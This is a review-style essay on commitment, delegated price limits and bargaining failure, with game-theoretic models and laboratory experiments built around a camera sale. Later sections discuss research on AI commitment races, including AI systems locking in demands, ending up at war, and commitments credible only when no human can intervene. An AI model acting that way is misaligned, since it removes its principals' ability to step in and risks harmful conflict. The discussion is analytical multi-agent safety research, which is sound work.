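Private information can also make a contract harder to renegotiate. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to deter a competitor. The competitor sees the contract before deciding whether to enter the market. The firm and the union can renegotiate afterwards, but by then the firm knows something that the union doesn't. This makes renegotiation hard enough that the contract can still deter entry.

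*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals who publicly announce their agents' contracts but can secretly renegotiate them. Whether the announcements have any effect depends partly on how each agent's actions change what is best for the other agent, and on whether those actions help or hurt the other principal.

Changing a limit does no harm if it happens early enough. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, although many more outcomes become possible, including one in which the firms maximise their joint profit. In the camera example, the seller can revise her floor as often as she likes before the buyer sees it, but being able to change it afterwards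 undermines it.

### When the delegate makes the final offer

A secret floor works differently if the seller's own agent makes the final offer. Suppose the agent is too eager to sell and would offer the camera for 50. With a floor of 85, it has to ask for at least 85. If it asks for exactly 85, a buyer who values the camera at 100 will accept, whether or not he knows about the floor.

In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) analyse this kind of control in general. A principal wants to reach a contract with another party but can't communicate with it directly, so she uses a delegate who has information she lacks. She can only decide in advance which menus of contracts he may offer. The delegate picks one of the permitted menus, or none. The other party then chooses a contract from the menu or walks away, and the delegate can't affect the outcome after that.

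Thereze and Vaidya compare this with what the principal could achieve by dealing directly with the delegate and the other party. They find that she can get the same results through the delegate if those results meet two extra conditions. Even after learning what the delegate knows, the other party must still be willing to take part and must still prefer the contract meant for it to those meant for others. The conditions are needed because the delegate's choice of menu may reveal what he knows before the other party chooses.

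In one application, a legislature lets an agency buy goods or services. The agency knows how much it needs them but tends to overspend, and neither it nor the legislature knows the supplier's costs. Under standard assumptions, the legislature's best policy is to set a ceiling on the price for each level of quality and let the agency offer any menu below it. The ceiling constrains only agencies whose needs are above a certain level. Like the seller's floor, it works whether or not the supplier knows about it, because the supplier only has to choose from the menu.

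Another application is to a seller who has to go through an intermediary who might keep the product for himself. If she ties the resale price to the price she charges him and promises to buy the product back, she can earn as much as she would from the best auction that included both him and the final buyer. If she can't offer to buy it back, she has to charge him less to be sure he will take the product.

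Restricting menus doesn't always work as well as dealing with both sides directly. Suppose two partners own a business, and the aim is for whoever values it more to end up with all of it, without outside money. A mediator who deals with both partners can arrange this if their shares are not too unequal. In Thereze and Vaidya's basic model, this outcome is impossible if one partner makes the offers, whatever their shares. If that partner values the business very little, he would almost certainly have to sell his share, and at a very low price, so he would rather walk away.

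### Announcing a limit and proving it

When the buyer makes the final offer, the seller needs him to believe in her floor. Her agent's word alone is cheap talk, the economists' term for a claim that the agent could make just as easily if it were false and that the buyer can't verify. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), an experiment based on the ultimatum game, proposers could let a third person decide how to split the money, and responders couldn't check whether they had. A significant share of proposers decided themselves but claimed to have delegated.

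To prove that she has a floor, the seller has to show the buyer something she couldn't show him without one. With software, she could let him inspect the rule that blocks any sale below 85, and he wouldn't have to read the rest of the program. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) shows that players can support a wide range of agreements even if each can see only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. These rules can be computer programs. For the camera, that class is all programs that refuse any price below 85.

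But proving what the program will do doesn't prove that the seller will keep using it. When the buyer makes a final offer of 80, she can edit the rule, start a copy of the agent without it or write to the buyer herself. Each option takes seconds and almost no effort, so the floor is little better than one she can change freely. The buyer would need proof that nobody can sell him the camera below 85 by any other route. An online marketplace could provide this if it held the listing, enforced the floor itself and refused to change it for a fixed period. That period would have to be longer than the buyer was willing to wait, or he could repeat his offer of 80 when it ended.

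## Theory: when both sides set hard limits

A marketplace that can hold the seller's floor for a fixed period can also hold a ceiling for the buyer. A floor of 85 would get the seller a better price if the buyer had no limit, and a ceiling of 55 would get the buyer a better price if the seller had none. If both limits are set, the sale fails because no price satisfies both.

The simplest model of this situation is the Nash demand game, which John Nash described in 1953. Two players each name the share they want without knowing the other's demand. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing.

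In the camera sale, the seller would name a floor and the buyer a ceiling. As with Fershtman and colleagues' public contracts, any price from 40 to 100 is an equilibrium if both sides name it. Even a floor of 100 and a ceiling of 40 are an equilibrium, because neither principal can gain by changing only their own limit. Chlaß and Miettinen also find many equilibria in a version of their 12-euro game where both players can commit. Any two demands that add up to 12 are an equilibrium, as long as the proposer asks for at least the 2 euros he would get without a deal. So a principal can't tell from the theory which limit to choose, and she can lose the sale if she guesses wrong.

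### A loose mandate or a firm one

Suppose each principal has only two options. A loose mandate lets the agent accept any price that its principal would accept. A firm mandate adds a hard limit: a floor of 85 for the seller or a ceiling of 55 for the buyer. The principals choose at the same time and can't change their minds, and both agents see both mandates before they bargain. Two loose agents settle at 70. If only one agent has a limit, the price is that limit, as Nash's bargaining solution predicts. These are the gains, with the seller's first:

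| | Buyer loose | Buyer firm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller loose | 30, 30 | 15, 45 |
| Seller firm | 45, 15 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer is loose, the seller prefers to be firm, because she gains 45 instead of 30. If the buyer is firm, she prefers to be loose, because she gains 15 instead of nothing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In two of its equilibria, one principal is firm and the other is loose. No sale fails in either, but nothing in the game determines which principal is firm.

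In a third equilibrium, both principals choose at random whether to be firm or loose. If the buyer is firm with probability *p*, a firm seller expects 45(1 − *p*) and a loose one expects 30(1 − *p*) + 15*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. The buyer faces the same calculation, so each is firm half the time, and a quarter of negotiations end in deadlock. Each principal expects to gain 22.5, compared with 30 if both were always loose. The equilibrium also describes a market in which no individual chooses at random, but half of all sellers and half of all buyers set firm limits and they meet at random.

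Chicken is not a delegation race, because a principal who expects a firm opponent does better with a loose mandate.

### Limits that sometimes fail

Now suppose each firm limit holds only with probability *q*, independently of the other side's. When a limit fails, the agent bargains as if its mandate were loose.

If only the seller is firm, she expects 45*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which is 30 + 15*q*, and the buyer expects 30 − 15*q*. If both are firm, both limits hold with probability *q*² and there is no sale. With probability *q*(1 − *q*) only the seller's limit holds and she gains 45, and with the same probability only the buyer's holds and she gains 15. If neither holds, she gains 30. Her expected gain, which is the same as the buyer's, is

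60*q*(1 − *q*) + 30(1 − *q*)² = 30(1 − *q*²).

For limits that hold 40% of the time, the table becomes:

| | Buyer loose | Buyer firm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller loose | 30, 30 | 24, 36 |
| Seller firm | 36, 24 | 25.2, 25.2 |

Each side now does better with a firm mandate, whatever the other does. Both therefore set limits, and each gains 25.2 when they could have had 30. This is a true delegation race, with the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

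The race occurs whenever *q* is below one half. For a seller who expects a firm buyer, choosing a floor over a loose mandate raises the price by 15, from 70 to 85, if the floor holds and the buyer's ceiling fails. If both limits hold, she loses 15 because she misses a sale at 55. The gain is more likely than the loss as long as limits fail more often than they hold.

When *q* is above one half, the game is chicken again. In the equilibrium where both principals choose at random, each is firm with probability 1/(2*q*). The results for different values of *q* are:

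| Chance that a firm limit holds | Principals who set one | Sales that fail | Expected gain of each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1% | 29.7 |
| 40% | 100% | 16% | 25.2 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 22.5 |

Making limits more reliable leaves both principals worse off until reliability reaches one half. Above that point, principals set firm limits less often, by just enough to keep the failure rate at a quarter.

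### Why both sides may claim everything

The failure rate stays this low only because the firm limits are fixed at 85 and 55. If they were 94 and 46 instead, a seller who accepted a ceiling of 46 would gain only 6, so she would have less to lose by being firm herself. A firm mandate would be the better choice against any opponent as long as *q* was below 0.8. In general, if the limits are *t* above and below 70, the race occurs when *q* is less than *t*/30.

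The most extreme limits, a seller's floor of 100 and a buyer's ceiling of 40, leave the other side nothing. A principal gains nothing by giving way to such a limit, so each should claim everything unless limits are certain to hold. If each limit holds with probability *q*, the sale fails with probability *q*². When limits hold 90% of the time, 81% of sales fail and each principal expects to gain 5.7. A principal who switched to a loose mandate while the other kept a hard limit would expect only 3.

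Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) analyses a close variant. Both players announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each privately learns how much he would lose by backing down. The loss is more than the whole surplus with probability *q*, and otherwise it is zero. Each player then decides whether to stick to his demand or accept the other's offer. Dutta shows that, for any *q* between zero and one, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

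The camera example shows why moderate limits may not last. Suppose both principals choose a limit of 70. If the seller raises hers to 100, she gains 30 when only her limit holds and loses 30 when both hold. If *q* is below one half, the gain is more likely than the loss, so she raises her limit.

If *q* is above one half, two limits of 70 pass this test. But they fail it in a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, in which committing has a small cost. If the buyer has a ceiling of 70, the seller's agent can get 70 without a floor, so the seller saves the cost of setting one. With no floor to meet, the buyer lowers his ceiling to 40. The seller would gain nothing from selling at 40, so she sets a floor of 100 in case his ceiling fails. Dutta reports that both players in the model demand the entire surplus. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015)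 lists the conditions for such a clash: commitments cost little, are irreversible, can be made only before the talks and may fail.

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the chance that a commitment succeeds, whatever the players demand. If the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn both costs almost exactly, a greedy demand also makes the opponent more likely to hold firm, because conceding becomes less attractive. This drawback is enough to rule out failure to agree in equilibrium when both players face the same uncertain cost, or when their costs are independent and high values are likely enough.

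The right assumption for an AI agent depends on why its limit might fail. A software fault is probably about as likely with a floor of 75 as with a floor of 95, so a fixed *q* is roughly right. A principal who steps in to rescue a deal will consider how much she stands to gain from it, as Dutta's players do.

Very leaky limits do little damage under either assumption. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes approach a generalised version of Nash's bargaining solution as both players' power to commit goes to zero. The first row of the table above, where everyone sets a firm limit but only 1% of sales fail, fits this result.

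### When principals can back down

If both sides know in advance what it will cost to back down, limits can change the terms of a deal without preventing it. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, lets each player claim a share and later give up part of it at a cost. Under certain assumptions the game has one equilibrium, in which a player gets a larger share if backing down costs him more. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes this equilibrium as efficient, meaning that none of the surplus is wasted. He also develops a simpler version in which each player either sticks to his demand or accepts the other's offer.

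In the camera sale, suppose that each principal pays 1 for every unit by which the final price misses their limit. The seller sets a floor of 85. The buyer could accept this and gain 15, but he does better by setting a ceiling of 65. The limits are then 20 apart, so whoever gives way pays 20. Accepting 65 would leave the seller with 25 − 20 = 5, while accepting 85 would leave the buyer with 15 − 20 = −5. The seller's high floor strengthens the buyer's position because he would rather have no deal than accept it. The seller would still rather accept 65 than have no deal, so the price is 65.

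A seller who foresees this asks for less. In Dutta's version, the principals set matching limits from the start, and with these costs the price can be anywhere from 60 to 80. If the seller had to pay 3 for every unit she conceded and the buyer still paid 1, the range would be 76 to 88. In equilibrium, neither principal pays the cost and no sale fails.

Limits that expire quickly also preserve agreement. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the players take turns making offers, and both can set a new limit before every round. Miettinen and Perea suggest that this could describe delegates who return to their principals for new instructions after each failed meeting. The player making the offer doesn't need a limit, because he can see the other player's limit and offer exactly that. The other player therefore sets the highest limit that the player making the offer is willing to meet. Only one player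 commits in each round, and the first offer is accepted.

Neither player takes everything, because each has to consider what he could get by waiting for the next round. With many possible rounds and negligible costs, the player who makes the first offer gets a share of δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. If δ is 0.9, he gets 28.4 of the camera's surplus of 60, and the other player gets 31.6. Without limits, the shares would be reversed.

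Limits that last for an unpredictable time are more harmful. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random, and a player whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. This suggests that, for two AI agents, a floor that expires after every round is less dangerous than an equally high one that may last for days.

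### The commitment race

In the first camera table, the seller gains 45 if the buyer sees her floor before choosing his mandate, because his best reply is a loose mandate. The buyer could do the same to her, so each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought carefully.

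His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect threats to work and give in to credible threats when resisting would leave them worse off. If two of them meet, the one that has already committed can largely control what the other does. An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, even if the other's commitment didn't come earlier in time.

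Each agent would benefit from learning more before it commits, but waiting gives the other a chance to commit first. Both may therefore commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands. One defines fairness by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and they end up at war. A milder version could happen in the camera sale. If an outside rule forbids prices below 60, Nash's solution gives a price of 70 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives 76. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 70 and the seller's agent refuses to accept less than 76, the sale fails and they lose the whole surplus of 60.

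Hammond and colleagues suggest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments are credible only when no human can step in. If they are right, nobody could save the deal when hard limits that both sides have set this way conflict.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) adds that a delay in verifying the other side's limits can have the same effect as simultaneous choice. Two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, then discover that the other had done the same. In the camera sale, these demands would be a seller's floor of 76 and a buyer's ceiling of 64. The risk lasts until one side can verify what the other has done.

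DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) gives a more general account of how such a situation might unfold. It covers two AI agents, Alice and Bob, and has two phases. In the second phase, each agent has committed to a single program and knows the other's. A program is a procedure that determines an agent's demands and what it will do if the talks fail. The agents either settle on compatible demands or do what their programs specify for failed talks.

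Most of the strategy takes place in the first phase. At any moment an agent can do one of three things:

- It can commit to some restriction on its future program, such as never accepting less than half.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

Closing a channel can be useful because a threat can't influence an agent that cannot learn of it. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has. Until she can, she may refuse to look at what Bob is doing, so that he has no reason to lock in a high demand. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, since Bob might do the same.

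Unlike Crawford or Muthoo, DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, because they may have mistaken beliefs about each other's commitments. That seems right for agents that meet once under unfamiliar rules, but it means the model gives no failure rate to compare with the quarter or the *q*² above. The model also leaves out private information, reputation and partly credible commitments, all of which matter in an ordinary sale.

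### Objections to the race argument

One objection is that a capable AI system would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the system has an incentive to commit before it has worked out which commitment to choose. At that point, even a system wiser than people overall might lack some of the knowledge it needs.

Another objection is that people could race in the same way but seldom do, since threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that software can make commitments no person could keep, may be able to prove them more easily, and may be less constrained by reputation. These differences are less clear in commerce. Someone selling a single camera has no reputation to protect, but a company whose purchasing agents deal with the same suppliers every week does.

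The most direct attack is on the idea of time pressure. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can take its time and settle on a moderate demand as long as it avoids looking at the other's commitment. The essay also proposes a way to limit the damage from small misjudgements. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of two points destroys 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

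An agent selling something indivisible, such as a camera, could get an effect similar to a partial sale by refusing unfair offers at random. Suppose the seller's agent regards 70 as fair, which would give the buyer a gain of 30, but the buyer insists on 55, which would give him 45. If the agent accepts 55 with a probability just under two thirds, the buyer's expected gain is slightly less than 30, so he has no reason to insist on 55. If he does so by mistake, the sale still usually goes through.

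The essay's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument about time. An agent might decide to resist all ultimatums except those from opponents that committed without foreseeing this exception. The exception would do no harm at first, because it couldn't encourage opponents that didn't know about it to commit. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that commits rashly and early wins after all.

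### Limits that depend on the other side's limit

Agents could also make their commitments conditional. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Ao and Wu recount in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) that such programs can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. More generally, they can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

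In the camera sale, the seller's program might contain the rule "If the buyer's program has a matching rule, sell at 70, and otherwise accept nothing below 85." The buyer's matching rule would be to pay 70 if the seller's program has such a rule, and otherwise to pay no more than 55. The camera would then sell at 70, and each side would gain 30. If the buyer replaced his rule with an unconditional ceiling of 55, there would be no sale. If he chose a loose mandate, he would pay 85 and gain only 15. Neither he nor the seller has a reason to change.

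But these rules would work equally well with any price from 55 to 85 in place of 70. The seller might bring a program set to 80 and the buyer one set to 60. Their rules would not match, so both would fall back on their firm limits and the sale would fail. Conditional commitments remove the reason to be firm against a cooperative opponent, but the two sides still have to agree on which price counts as cooperative.

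These programs also have practical problems. The simplest ones check whether the other program is identical to their own, so a harmless difference in wording would defeat them. Ao and Wu cite 2025 work by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on programs that simulate each other instead of checking for an exact match. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a related device in which players can commit to actions that depend on the other's commitment, or choose not to commit. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues object in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that such devices require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Few principals would want to do this in a negotiation, because the code might show the lowest price they would take.

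Zhu and colleagues propose a protocol that reveals less. Each agent announces what it plans to do next, sees the others' plans and decides whether to commit. The plans become binding only if every agent commits; otherwise, all agents act freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma under this protocol, and that both players prefer it to the other equilibria. They also trained agents to use the protocol in several simulated dilemmas, and these agents earned more than agents trained with the other methods tested.

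Whether the protocol would help the camera's buyer and seller depends on how reliable their limits are. If limits hold 40% of the time, the protocol solves the race, because both principals expect 25.2 from acting freely and would get 30 each by committing to loose mandates. If limits always hold, the game is chicken, and the protocol may not work because a seller who expects the buyer to give way would gain 45 by declining to commit.

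### Making deadlock less costly

A different approach keeps the limits but reduces the damage when they clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in work published in 2022. DiGiovanni's agenda informally defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but commit in advance to a less harmful outcome if they fail to agree. For example, two AI systems might simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one.

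In the camera example, the principals could agree that if both limits hold, the sale will still go through at 70. This changes the entry for two firm mandates in the first table from 0, 0 to 30, 30 and leaves the other three the same. As long as both principals choose their mandates as before, neither can end up worse off.

The two sides may choose differently under the new rule. Suppose the buyer has been giving way to a firm seller because he feared losing the sale. With the new rule he can set a ceiling of 55 without any risk. The seller's gain then falls from 45 to 30, so she would have done better to reject the rule. DiGiovanni discusses this problem at length. An agent will want to know that the other side won't demand more because failure has become less harmful. One possible condition is that each agent must make the same demands as it would if the other had refused to take part.

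The principals also have to agree on the fallback. The seller would like the price after a deadlock to be 80 and the buyer would like 60, so they may have the same dispute over the fallback price. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents can each prefer the same improvement. In their scheme, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully. For limits of 85 and 55, each principal would gain at least 15 after a deadlock. But the result assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. It also restricts what they believe about opponents who refuse to take part.

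Surrogate goals are extra goals that a principal might give her agent to deflect threats. They are another form of safe Pareto improvement. They seem to have little use in a simple sale, where the worst the other side can do is walk away, but they are more useful in disputes where one side can threaten harm.

### A visible constraint that others can exploit

In Ao and Wu's own model, published in November 2026, an AI agent's constraint helps the other side. People meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. In their example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people always prefer to defect. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, so they cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do so.

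Because nobody can see who is selfish, conditional cooperators defect like everyone else if they make up less than half the population. Ao and Wu then let each person choose between an unconstrained agent and a "moral AI" that can only cooperate. The other side sees this choice before it acts. Conditional cooperators with unconstrained agents will cooperate with a moral AI because they know it can't defect.

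Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 60% of them choose the moral AI. Those who do average a payoff of 1, because they get 3 when they meet another conditional cooperator, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. Conditional cooperators with unconstrained agents average 1.4, and selfish people, who exploit every moral AI they meet, average 1.8. Moral AI users still think their choice is worthwhile because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake.

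Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher material payoffs gradually become more common. Under this assumption, the moral AI makes cooperation possible for a time but also reduces the share of conditional cooperators, whose preferences created the demand for it. Once that share falls to one sixth, nobody wants the moral AI any more.

They consider three extensions:

- People may fail to see which agent the other side is using. The moral AI then has less influence, and conditional cooperators stop using it sooner. If they can see it 80% of the time, its use ends when their share falls to about 21%.
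- The constraint may sometimes fail. If it leaves the user free to choose 20% of the time, its use continues until the share falls to about 14%. Other conditional cooperators still trust the moral AI, and its user sometimes regains the option to defect.
- People may refuse to interact after seeing the other side's agent. One equilibrium then has everyone using the moral AI and refusing to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types get 3, so selfish people have no advantage. But there are other equilibria in which they still do better.

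Little of this applies directly to price limits. The moral AI can't take advantage of the other side, so a self-interested opponent exploits it. An agent with a price floor can't give way, so the same opponent concedes to it if he has no limit of his own. In the camera sale, the nearest equivalent to a moral AI is an agent that can never have a firm limit. A buyer who saw that the seller was using one would set a ceiling of 55 and leave her with 15.

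A leak can make the moral AI more attractive to its user, but a seller who is the only one with a limit expects 30 + 15*q*, so any leak costs her money. A leak can help her only when the buyer is also firm, because a failed limit may then save the sale. Ao and Wu add the right to refuse as an extension, whereas every sale includes it from the start. Their moral AI users refuse in order to avoid being exploited, but two agents with incompatible price limits refuse a deal that both principals wanted.

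## Experiments in which people bind themselves

Economists have tested some of these predictions on people. In the simplest experiments, participants limit their own later choices and then bargain for themselves, while a computer enforces the limits. Any change in the outcome must then come from the limits, because there is no delegate who could misunderstand them or have other aims. But these experiments can't show whether people set harsher limits when someone else has to apply them, or whether the other side takes a refusal from a delegate less personally. They also don't measure how often delegates break their limits.

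### A minimum the other side can see

Chlaß and Miettinen ran their 12-euro game with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each student was either a proposer or a responder for 16 rounds and met a new opponent every time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A third of the students played each of these versions:

- In the plain ultimatum game, the responder fixed a minimum and the proposer made his offer without seeing it.
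- In the responder-only version, the computer showed the proposer her minimum before he made his offer.
- In the two-sided version, both players committed to a minimum share at the same time and saw each other's figure before the proposer made his offer.

Nobody could lower a commitment. Even the plain game therefore had a hard limit, and the responder-only version made that limit visible.

No responder with a visible minimum demanded 10 euros, the amount they should demand in theory. The average demand in the two versions with visible commitments was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was 6, half the money. The 6.4 figure is probably a little too high, because the regression behind it treats a demand of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. Responders did see some of the value of committing. By the last round, their visible minimums were 2.4 to 2.7 euros higher than the hidden ones in the plain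 game. But they were much less greedy than the plain game's proposers, who had a similar advantage. Seven of those proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

Averaged over all rounds, responders earned 1.24 euros more with visible minimums than in the plain game. The table shows how payoffs changed from the first round to the last, based on trend lines that Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to their data. Each failed bargain costs a pair 10 euros, so the payoffs also imply a failure rate.

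| | Responder's payoff, first and last round | Proposer's payoff, first and last round | Implied failures, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ultimatum game | 4.0, 3.6 | 5.4, 5.9 | 26%, 25% |
| Only the responder commits | 4.7, 5.9 | 5.1, 5.7 | 21%, 3% |
| Both commit | 4.1, 6.0 | 4.8, 6.1 | 31%, 0% |

(The last pair of payoffs adds up to slightly more than 12 because the lines are only approximations.)

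By the last round, responders who could commit earned 2.3 or 2.4 euros more than those in the plain game, but proposers earned about the same in all three versions. The responders' extra money therefore came mainly from bargains that would otherwise have failed. In the plain game, the proposer had to guess the least the responder would accept, and he guessed too low about a quarter of the time. When he could see her minimum, agreement in the last round was more likely than in the plain game, by 21 percentage points if only the responder could commit and by 26 points if both could. In the published abstract, Chlaß and Miettinen report that efficiency was almost 100% in the late rounds.

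The first-round results look very different. Chlaß and Miettinen write that commitments made agreement more likely from the outset, but their trend lines imply only a small improvement in round 1 when the responder alone could commit. When both players could commit, the trend lines imply slightly more failures to agree than in the plain game, and the responder's gain was also close to zero at first. These figures are probably more relevant than the last round's to anyone who bargains only once.

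### Both sides settle on half

When both players could commit, proposers had nothing to gain by committing, because they could wait and match the responder's minimum. They committed anyway, and by the end nearly every commitment on either side was 5 or 6 euros. Responders also asked for about 0.3 euros less than when only they could commit. When only responders could commit, around a fifth of their commitments were for more than half the money throughout the experiment, and proposers partly learned to give in to them.

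The students settled on half of the total, or 6 euros each, rather than half of the surplus. The proposer was sure of 2 euros without a deal, so an even split of the surplus would have given him 7 euros and the responder 5. The option of committing therefore gave responders slightly more than this standard baseline, but less than the 10 euros that the theory predicted.

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations for this moderation. One is that people dislike unequal outcomes, which accounts for the pull towards 6 but not for why proposers in the plain game asked for so much more than responders in a mirror-image position. Another is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. That fits the results of the responder-only version, but it can't explain why proposers committed to an equal split when waiting was safer.

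Chlaß and Miettinen favour two explanations, both based on how a commitment changes the other person's options. In a model of reciprocity, a responder who demands more than half takes away the proposer's chance of an equal or better share, and he may want to hurt her in return. If she asks for half, he has no reason to retaliate. In the other model, people care whether both sides have similar freedom to choose, and expect compensation when that freedom is unequal. A moderate commitment reduces a powerful proposer's power without removing it. Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a test of moral reasoning and found that those who argued from equal rights tended to behave as this model predicts. The evidence doesn't clearly separate the two models, since both predict equal splits and few failures.

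A responder who expects some proposers to be spiteful also has a selfish reason to moderate her demand. A proposer who refuses a demand of 6 euros gives up 4 euros to punish her, but refusing a demand of 9 costs him only 1 euro, and refusing 10 costs him nothing. Demanding 8 earns her more on average than a guaranteed 6 only if proposers accept more than three-quarters of the time.

### Choosing how firm to be

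Unlike these students, responders in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) chose how binding their commitments were. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder announced a minimum and chose a penalty she would pay if she accepted less.

As with Schelling's bet on the house, a small penalty won't hold her to her minimum. If her minimum is 6 and the penalty is 4, she still gains by accepting 5. She needs a penalty of about 6 to make the minimum fully credible, and she pays it only if she accepts less.

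Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their minimum fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more to those who did. Women and people who disliked inequality were especially likely to choose partial commitments.

Responders might commit only partially to avoid deadlock in case the proposer also has a minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders what the proposer's minimum was. As Chlaß and Miettinen describe the study, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they had this information, which suggests that they did not choose weak penalties to leave more room for a deal. But in Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, responders asked for less when the proposer could commit too. This may be because commitments in that experiment were irreversible, so incompatible ones were certain to prevent a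 deal.

People who instruct an AI agent face a similar choice between a fixed minimum and one they can override. If they behave like these responders, many will keep the option to override even when it weakens their bargaining position.

### A binding offer against an argument about fairness

In real negotiations, people also argue about what is fair. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, gave 172 participants two plausible standards of fairness. Each pair played the heads of two departments dividing a salary budget. In earlier years, the better performer had received 75% of it. A general knowledge quiz decided who was the better performer this time. That person could appeal to the precedent, and the other to an equal split.

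One group of pairs had ten minutes to exchange offers and messages. In another group, the better performer could also stop the talks at any point and make one final offer that he could not take back. The last group had no talks, and the better performer made a final offer.

| | Better performer's average share of agreed deals | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 55% | 1 of 29 |
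| Talks, with the option of a final offer | 60% | 0 of 29 |
| Final offer only | 64% | 2 of 28 |

People who could commit got better deals, though the gain was far smaller than a simple model of selfish players predicts. Only three of the 29 people with the option used it, and they averaged 69%. The other 26 averaged 58%, so having the option seems to have helped even those who didn't use it.

The option helped by making the other side concede more readily. When the better performer opened the talks, the other person's first reply conceded him 54% if he had the option and 45% if he didn't. Opening offers were almost identical with and without the option. People's private opinions about what a neutral arbitrator would call fair also barely differed, so they hadn't come to think that the better performer deserved more.

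Nearly all the deals fell between 50% and 75%. Bolton and Karagözoğlu explain this by assuming that most people will compromise as far as the other side's favourite standard but would rather have no deal than go beyond it. A final offer of 70% was therefore acceptable, while 90% probably would not have been. The last two groups are harder to compare, because the pairs who could only make a final offer also couldn't talk. When failures are counted as zero, the better performers in those two groups did equally well.

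### Opponents who never give way

The limits in these experiments were either visible or absent. In many negotiations, each side knows only that the other might have a limit. Economists model this with "obstinate types", players who insist on a fixed share and reject anything less. Even if these players are rare, an ordinary player has a reason to imitate them, and two imitators can hold out against each other for a long time. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, found that people in the laboratory do imitate obstinate types.

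Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, ran a larger test with 392 participants in Norway and Denmark. Two players took turns making offers, and the sum they were dividing shrank by 10% after every round. In some groups, a quarter of each participant's opponents were computer programs that demanded 70% and never accepted less. Participants knew this but not which opponents were programs. In some groups with programs and some without, a player could also end the talks, which gave each side a third of what was left.

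When there were programs and no way to leave, 45% of people's opening demands were for exactly 70%. With the option to leave, this fell to 13%. Someone who faces a demand for 70% gets more by leaving with a third than by accepting 30%, so the bluff no longer works. The option also reduced the average delay for pairs of human players from 1.6 extra rounds to 0.3.

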